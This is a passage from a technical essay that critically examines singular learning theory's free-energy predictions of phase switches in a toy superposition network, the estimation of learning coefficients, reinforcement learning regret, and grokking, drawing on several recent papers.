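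Ideally, output $j$ would equal $\mu$ and the other five would be zero. But a plane has room for only four vectors without any two forming an acute angle, so with more than four the neighbours interfere. Negative biases suppress part of the interference. Three critical sets matter most in the experiment:

- In the pentagon, five vectors of length 1.17 point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each with bias −0.28. The network ignores the sixth feature, whose vector only has to stay short and whose bias only has to stay negative.
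- The $5^+$ solution is a pentagon whose sixth vector is zero and whose sixth bias is exactly 1/12. This is the sixth feature's average value, which the network outputs for every input.
- In the hexagon, all six features have vectors of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62.

Each learning coefficient $\lambda$ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the vectors together never changes the loss, which leaves 17 directions for the hexagon, so $\lambda = 17/2$. In the pentagon, the sixth vector and its bias can also change without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and $\lambda = 7$. In the $5^+$ solution, changing those three parameters does raise the loss, so $\lambda = 8.5$.

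| Phase | $\lambda$ | Loss | Constant from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| $5^+$ | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

With a standard normal prior, the constant is again half the squared length of the weight vector, and the hexagon's is larger by 2.75. The two local free energies are therefore equal when

$$-0.02055\,n + 1.5\log n + 2.75 = 0,$$

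which gives $n = 601$. Without the constant, the switch would come at about 445. If we consider only these two phases, the formula gives the pentagon 86 per cent of the posterior at $n = 500$ and 14 per cent at $n = 700$.

The $5^+$ phase fits better than the pentagon, but the formula predicts that it never has the lowest free energy. Its free energy falls below the pentagon's only above about $n = 1{,}600$, because its loss is just 0.007 lower and it has to fix three more weights. It has the same learning coefficient as the hexagon and a higher loss, so only its smaller constant can give it a lower free energy than the hexagon, and it does so only below about $n = 202$.

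### What the sampler found

Chen and colleagues drew from the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a Markov chain method that uses the gradient of the posterior density to make long moves through weight space. For each data set, they ran six chains from random starting points, each for 5,000 iterations after a burn-in of 500. Keeping every tenth draw gave 3,000 weight vectors per data set. They repeated this for ten data sets at each sample size and averaged the share of draws in each phase.

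The hexagon became more probable than the pentagon between $n = 600$ and $n = 700$, close to the predicted 601. The $5^+$ phase appeared alongside them but was never the most probable.

Two smaller versions of the network also behaved as the authors expected. With four features, the square fits exactly, and it held the most posterior mass at every sample size. With five features, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon, and a lower-loss variant of the square never held the most mass. But the five-feature case is a weak test of where the switch occurs, because the authors list four values for the square's learning coefficient. With their losses and prior constants, these values give switch points ranging from about $n = 186$ to $n = 383$.

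Only a narrow range of sample sizes can test the formula. Below $n = 400$, the phase labels are unreliable, and squares with higher loss start to matter, though their theoretical curves rely on estimated learning coefficients. At large $n$, where the formula should be most accurate, the sampler becomes unreliable because each phase is so concentrated that chains rarely leave it. At $n = 4{,}000$, most chains started in the $5^+$ region and stayed there, and only one of them reached the hexagon, so the measured shares reflected where the chains had started.

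### Is the agreement as close as it looks?

The predicted switch at $n = 601$ depends on whether the loss includes a factor of $\frac12$. The authors' probability model is proportional to $\exp(-\frac12\|x - f(x,w)\|^2)$, where $f(x,w)$ is the network's output, and they state that the sampler used this likelihood. But their tabulated losses and theoretical curves use the squared error without the $\frac12$. If the sampler did include it, the loss gap is about 0.0103 instead of 0.0206, and with their constants the predicted switch moves to about $n = 1{,}320$.

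The constants are incomplete as well. Counting the symmetric copies moves the prediction only from 601 to 611. The curvatures have a larger effect. Taking second derivatives of the paper's exact formula for the loss at the two polygons gives 17 curvatures for the hexagon and 14 for the pentagon, which together shift the difference in constants by about 3.2 nats in the hexagon's favour. Rotating the hexagon also traces a longer circle of equivalent weights than rotating the pentagon, which adds another 0.2 nats in the hexagon's favour and roughly cancels the effect of the copies.

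The limits on the pentagon's sixth vector and bias also matter, because the authors' constant treats these weights as if they could move freely. By a rough numerical estimate, only about 6 per cent of their prior probability lies where the loss stays close to the pentagon's at the sample sizes near the switch. This raises the pentagon's free energy by about 2.8 nats.

| Constant terms included | Predicted switch without the factor of ½ | With it |
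|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 1,010 |
| Prior density | 601 | 1,320 |
| Prior density and copies | 611 | 1,340 |
| Also curvature and rotation | 415 | 830 |
| Also the limits on the sixth vector and bias | about 250 | about 500 |

In the last two rows, including the factor exactly doubles the critical sample size, because halving the loss has the same effect on the local free energies as halving $n$.

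Neither value in the last row falls within the observed range, but the table does not account for sampling noise. This noise favours the pentagon, which can omit whichever feature happens to contribute least to the data. Correcting roughly for the noise, and for the prior pulling the weights towards zero, gives about 400 without the factor and about 650 with it.

On this estimate, the observed switch fits the likelihood the authors state. Their prediction of 601 would then be close because leaving out the factor and leaving out the constants shift it in opposite directions. But the estimate uses Gaussian approximations at small effective sample sizes, and an error of one nat would shift the second figure by more than 100 data points.

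The draws at $n = 1{,}000$ are also weak evidence for a smaller effective loss gap, though noise in that data set could explain them too. With the tabulated losses and the constants from Chen and colleagues, the pentagon should have about 0.06 per cent of the posterior, or about two draws in 3,000, and the $5^+$ phase should have practically none. But they describe a minor cluster of pentagons and a small number of $5^+$ solutions in one run. The code linked from Susan Wei's web page for the paper should show which likelihood they sampled.

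This uncertainty does not affect the experiment's main qualitative result, that the posterior favoured the pentagon over the hexagon when data were scarcer, although the hexagon fits better, and moved to the hexagon as $n$ grew. The close numerical match is weaker evidence for the formula, because the prediction leaves out terms of several nats.

### Estimating the learning coefficient inside a phase

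In most networks nobody can count the constrained directions, so researchers estimate $\lambda$ from samples near a chosen weight vector $w^*$. The usual method is a local version of WBIC. It samples from the distribution

$$\exp\left(-\frac{n}{\log n}L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right),$$

up to a normalising constant. The second term keeps the samples close to $w^*$. The estimate is then

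$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{average of } nL_n(w) - nL_n(w^*)}{\log n}.$$

Chen and colleagues drew the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which at each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and adds random noise. They took 500 steps from each weight vector, using the full data set at every step, with a step size of 0.001 and $\gamma = 1$.

Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates of the learning coefficient for the most degenerate squares, although the true value is always positive. By the formula, the estimate is negative when the average loss of the samples is lower than the loss at $w^*$, for example because $w^*$ is a saddle and the samples drift downhill. They report that adjusting the step size corrects the problem, but they could not choose a step size in advance for every point of a training run. They therefore kept it fixed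 and relied on the order of the estimates, which they found was still right.

An accurate order is not enough to predict a switch. The predicted switch would move from 601 to about 429 if the difference in learning coefficients between the pentagon and the hexagon were 1 instead of 1.5, and to about 782 if it were 2. An error of 0.5 in one estimate therefore matters as much as the prior's entire contribution.

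Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, ran the estimator on models whose learning coefficients are known. One family consisted of linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and $r$ hidden units. When the true matrix has rank $r$, the learning coefficient is $100r - 0.5r^2$. A curve fitted to the estimates had the right shape, but its terms $87.3r - 0.43r^2$ were each 13 or 14 per cent too small.

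Polynomial regression gave a larger discrepancy. This model is regular, so $\lambda$ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients, which rules out Lakkapragada's suggestion that the estimates are low because different coefficients can give the same function on a restricted interval.

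A more likely explanation is that many changes to the coefficients have too little effect to detect. The degrees went up to about 1,000, but each data set had 500 points, which can constrain at most 500 coefficients. A narrower interval also makes the high powers of the input smaller. The method would be estimating an effective value of $\lambda$ for that amount of data, as in the earlier example where adding a very weak dependence on a weight raised $\lambda$ but hardly moved the switch. Such a value can help predict a posterior at similar sample sizes, but not at much larger ones.

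### Comparing training runs with the posterior

Chen and colleagues also trained the six-feature network by stochastic gradient descent, starting from squares with a little noise added. The runs stayed near one polygon for a while, with the loss almost constant, and then moved quickly to another. Each drop in loss came with a rise in $\hat\lambda$.

They propose that every such transition in training has a "Bayesian antecedent", meaning that the posterior switches between the same two phases at some sample size. To check this, they compared the local free energies for every transition they had seen. They found evidence of a switch for all but two. In those two, the switch would occur at such small $n$ that slight errors in $\lambda$ or the constants could remove it.

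The hypothesis requires only that the posterior switch between phases at some sample size, which need not be the size of the training set. Some runs with 1,000 training examples moved from the pentagon to the $5^+$ solution. By the authors' values, the posterior makes that switch at about $n = 1{,}600$, so these runs moved to the less probable phase. The omitted constants could reverse that ranking. They could not plausibly make the $5^+$ solution more probable than the hexagon at $n = 1{,}000$, but none of the observed runs moved from a pentagon to a hexagon.

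A fall in loss with a rise in $\hat\lambda$ is limited evidence for the free energy formula, because many learning processes that start with a crude solution and refine it would show the same pattern. The formula specifically predicts that the two quantities trade off at a rate of $(\log n)/n$, and a training run at fixed $n$ does not measure that rate.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends both the theory and this kind of observation to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with the regret, which is the difference between the best achievable average reward and the agent's average reward. It defines a generalised posterior proportional to the prior times $e^{-nG_n(w)}$, where $G_n$ is an estimate of the regret from $n$ recorded episodes. Under suitable conditions, the free energy of a region again contains a $\lambda\log n$ term.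 The posterior should therefore move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret as $n$ grows.

In the experiment, an agent learned to find a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then went reliably towards the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. The regret fell sharply at each transition, and $\hat\lambda$ rose. The order of policies agrees with the prediction, but these are training runs, so they do not test the generalised posterior or any critical sample size.

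The reinforcement learning paper also cites work by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on transformers, the networks behind language models. Those transformers learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input, and during training they acquire a ridge regression solution and later lose it. We would expect this from the selection rule if a more complex solution with lower loss overtook the ridge solution, but the link between training and the theory is a conjecture.

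### Grokking as a change of phase

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. It seems to involve two solutions that fit the training data equally well, so any difference in their posterior probability would have to come from their learning coefficients or the constant terms.

Lakkapragada tested whether free energy also predicts how long the change takes. The hypothesis, based on the Arrhenius law from chemistry, was that the waiting time depends exponentially on the difference in free energy before and after the change. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add two numbers modulo 53, using 40 per cent of all pairs. Only 168 grokked. Among those, the waiting time varied with the free energy difference in the expected direction, but the fit was weak.

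A repetition with 60 superposition networks was inconclusive, and the slope of the fitted line changed sign depending on the method used to detect transitions. Neither experiment sampled a posterior. In chemistry, the Arrhenius law concerns the height of the barrier between two states, but Lakkapragada used the difference between the states and leaves the estimation of barriers to future work. A failure of this hypothesis would therefore be weak evidence against the selection rule, which does not predict how long a change takes.

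*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* asks which of the two solutions the posterior prefers, and treats the timing as a separate question about the optimiser. It studies the same kind of addition task with networks of one hidden layer, whose $K$ units square their inputs. For a generic solution that uses every unit, it derives

$$\lambda = \tfrac12K(3p-1),$$

where $p$ is the modulus. With $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, this is 80,896, slightly less than half of the network's 162,816 weights. For the early solution that memorises the training data, the paper gives a range from $\frac12p(2p-1)$ to $\frac12pK$, or from about 2,783 to 27,136.

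The paper argues that the solution that generalises has the smaller coefficient, but these formulas give it a coefficient about three times the upper limit for memorisation, which is 27,136. The two values are not comparable, because the memorisation formula holds the weights into the hidden units fixed and counts only the output weights. It therefore describes a smaller model, not a phase of the full network. The trained solution might also use fewer distinct units, as the paper allows, and its coefficient would fall below 27,136 if it used no more than 343 of the 1,024. However, the final estimates rose in proportion to the width of the network, which suggests that wider networks do use more units.

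The evidence for the ranking therefore comes from estimates during training. Averaged over 100 random seeds, $\hat\lambda$ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new data improved and training accuracy stayed almost unchanged. This resembles a Type B transition, where complexity falls at equal loss. After the networks generalised, $\hat\lambda$ kept falling until it levelled off, while the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures, began to rise.

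These runs followed gradient descent on a fixed data set, so they do not show how much posterior mass either solution has. The two solutions also have equal loss only on that data set. A solution that memorised the training pairs makes errors on other pairs, so its population loss is higher, and as more data were added, the penalty for those errors in the posterior would grow in proportion to $n$. The learning coefficient could therefore decide between the two solutions only while the training data contained too few examples to distinguish them.
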